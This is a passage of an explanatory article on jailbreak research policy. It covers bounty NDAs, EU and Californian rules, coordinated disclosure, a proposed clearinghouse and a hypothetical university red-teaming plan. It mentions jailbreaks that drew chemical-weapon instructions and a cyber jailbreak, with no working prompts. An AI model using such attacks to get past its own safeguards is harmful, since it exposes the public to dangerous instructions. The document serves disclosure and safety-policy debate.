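Some secrecy is justified, because a working jailbreak for biological weapons could be very dangerous. But Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* applied its NDA to all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Regulators and customers therefore can't learn from the testers how often the safeguards failed. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

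Most other jailbreaks fall outside the bounties. OpenAI's public safety programme excludes those that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. Anthropic's security bounty also excludes jailbreaks, but gives an email address for reporting them. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's reward programme excludes them too, but the company still encourages people to report them.

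Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. When they tried Google's reporting tools, the "thumbs-down" button gave no acknowledgement, and neither it nor the legal complaints form had a way to describe how a jailbreak worked.

An email address for reports doesn't guarantee a reply either. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper told SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. This is one case, and the account is his own, but a company that took such reports seriously would have answered him.

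Access programmes serve other purposes. CyberScoop reports that some members of OpenAI's red-teaming network may work only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has a "Red Team Access" tier for authorised penetration testing, but Anthropic says its usage policy still applies in full, so the ban on unauthorised jailbreaking remains.

### European and Californian rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to what Longpre and colleagues proposed. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or use their findings as a threat.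 They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

A ban on technical retaliation should cover account suspensions, and the time limit would prevent the permanent silence that the bounty agreements allow. However, the code is voluntary and protects evaluators who obtain access under the scheme, so a hobbyist who starts testing without applying shouldn't expect to benefit.

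California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The disclosure rule may encourage developers to invite more outside evaluators, but the employee protections don't cover outside researchers, such as a university team.

### When one jailbreak works on several chatbots

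In *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher privately reports a flaw, gives the company a limited time to fix it (the *embargo*), and then publishes. When a software flaw affects several companies, an intermediary can contact all of them and agree on a publication date. The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this since 1988.

Jailbreaks are harder to disclose safely than software flaws, which a patch can often close. A jailbreak may work on models from different companies, even when the models share no code, and each company's fix may stop only close variants. Researchers who wait until the problem is fully fixed may never publish, but if they publish the full method on a fixed date, some chatbots may still be vulnerable.

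The order of reports also matters, because if B announces a fix for the jailbreak before C has heard about it, attackers may guess that C has the same weakness. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* sensibly asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected AI company. But Anthropic's biology bounty forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks outside the programme without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally unclear whether either company's NDA permits a report to another developer.

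They ask developers to make four changes now:

- Limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the standard for grading a jailbreak's severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year round and across many types of harm.
- Regularly share data on jailbreaks and fixes with other developers.

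The proposed NDA would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. This would address much of the patching problem, since publication would no longer depend on a perfect fix and the working prompts would stay secret.

In the medium term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. It would check researchers' identities, grade their reports against a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund that the developers provide. It would also publish statistics on how often each model had been jailbroken and how long the fixes took.

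In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center. This is a small start, and it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

The clearinghouse is a good idea, but it would need unusually strong security, because a collection of working jailbreaks for every major chatbot would be worth stealing. The companies it graded would also fund it. Gleave's organisation does this kind of testing and would benefit from better reporting channels, so the proposal is partly self-interested.

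The dispute over Fable 5 shows why a common grading standard would help. The US government reportedly suspended access to the model days after its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that less capable models found the same software flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could reproduce the one attack demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but an agreed standard would have let both sides test it.

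On the draft severity scale from Anthropic and its partners, a jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Assessors can raise a jailbreak's rating above its calculated score, for example if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

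Companies may have a financial reason to avoid reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help claimants prove negligence, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this fear may explain some of the companies' silence. A clearinghouse would weaken that incentive, because a company couldn't easily deny receiving a report that an independent body had logged.

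### The case against wider protection

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals couldn't get safe-harbour protection just by claiming to be researchers, because the protection depends on what someone did, which a court or company can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt people wouldn't qualify, so the law would deter criminals as much as before.

Reviewing a tester's conduct afterwards works well for a legal safe harbour, because a lawsuit comes after the event anyway. It works less well for a technical safe harbour, which exempts accounts from suspension, because a dishonest user may obtain dangerous instructions long before anyone reviews their conduct. An exemption for dangerous subjects should therefore require identity checks in advance, while someone testing whether a chatbot will insult people could reasonably rely on an appeal.

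Another worry is that companies would receive more reports than they could handle. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) says that the software project curl announced the end of its bounty because it couldn't cope with poor AI-generated submissions, some of which described functions that didn't exist. pwnkit makes a tool for finding such flaws, so it isn't neutral, but the complaint is easy to believe. According to pwnkit, HackerOne now permanently bans people for a third offence, including fabricating patches and submitting reports in bulk. Where a programme forbids automated tools, running one breaks the rules even if it finds a real flaw.

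An automated jailbreak agent could make this much worse by producing thousands of transcripts overnight. But developers can automatically replay a transcript and reject it if the jailbreak doesn't work, which is harder to do with a vague claim about a software bug. They could also accept one report per method instead of one per conversation. Experts would still have to assess whether the answers were dangerous, so a company that lets anyone test its models would need more staff.

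Critics also fear that protected researchers would publish methods that criminals could copy. The proposals by Longpre and by Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't require companies to allow this, since researchers can describe a weakness in general terms and keep the prompts private. Even a general description can help a skilled attacker, so biological jailbreaks may need a longer embargo than most. But permanent secrecy would prevent other researchers from checking the results or building on them.

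Researchers object that companies keep too much control over who may test. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved the chance of getting into the company's programmes. Contacts don't solve everything, though. Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and set their own timetables for fixes.

Companies need to know who will receive their questions about biological weapons. That justifies checking a person's identity and experience, but not rejecting someone because her last paper embarrassed the company. Having universities approve testers would reduce this conflict of interest. It would also leave out hobbyists, who would still need an open channel like the one for Fable 5.

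### The university team's options

Suppose again that the university team rents an attacker model from A to test the chatbots of B (OpenAI) and C (Anthropic).

Written permission from all three companies would suit the team best, since each company could exempt the team's accounts and waive its own claims. The letters should describe the test, let the team publish its success rates after a fixed period, and name an employee who can reverse an automatic ban. The university would still be exposed to claims by outsiders unless a provider agreed to cover them.

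The two biology bounties would permit a narrower test. The team could earn up to $85,000 for jailbreaking both models. But it would have to work on the companies' own biological questions, and the NDAs would probably stop it from publishing the comparison it set out to make between the two chatbots' resistance. The Fable 5 channel would let it publish, but only about cyber jailbreaks of one model.

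If B and C both adopted HackerOne's statement, they would give up their right to sue over qualifying research, and the team could use its own harmful requests. A could adopt the statement too and still argue that its promise didn't apply, because the statement covers research on the adopting company's system and the team is only using A's model to write messages. The team should ask A for written permission even if B and C welcome the test.

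Under the EU code, the team could apply to B and C as an independent evaluator if both had signed the safety chapter. If they accepted, the team would have protection from bans and lawsuits and could normally publish within 30 business days. It would still need A's permission.

A statutory defence would be most useful if the team worked in Manchester and the defence the UK government is considering also covered jailbreak tests. The team could then defend itself against a computer-misuse charge, but B could still close the team's account on the first night.

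If B refuses permission, the team can test C and an open-weight model on its own computers. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly because they could test them without risking account closure. The team would get a publishable comparison with much less legal risk, but it wouldn't learn how well B's chatbot resists attack.
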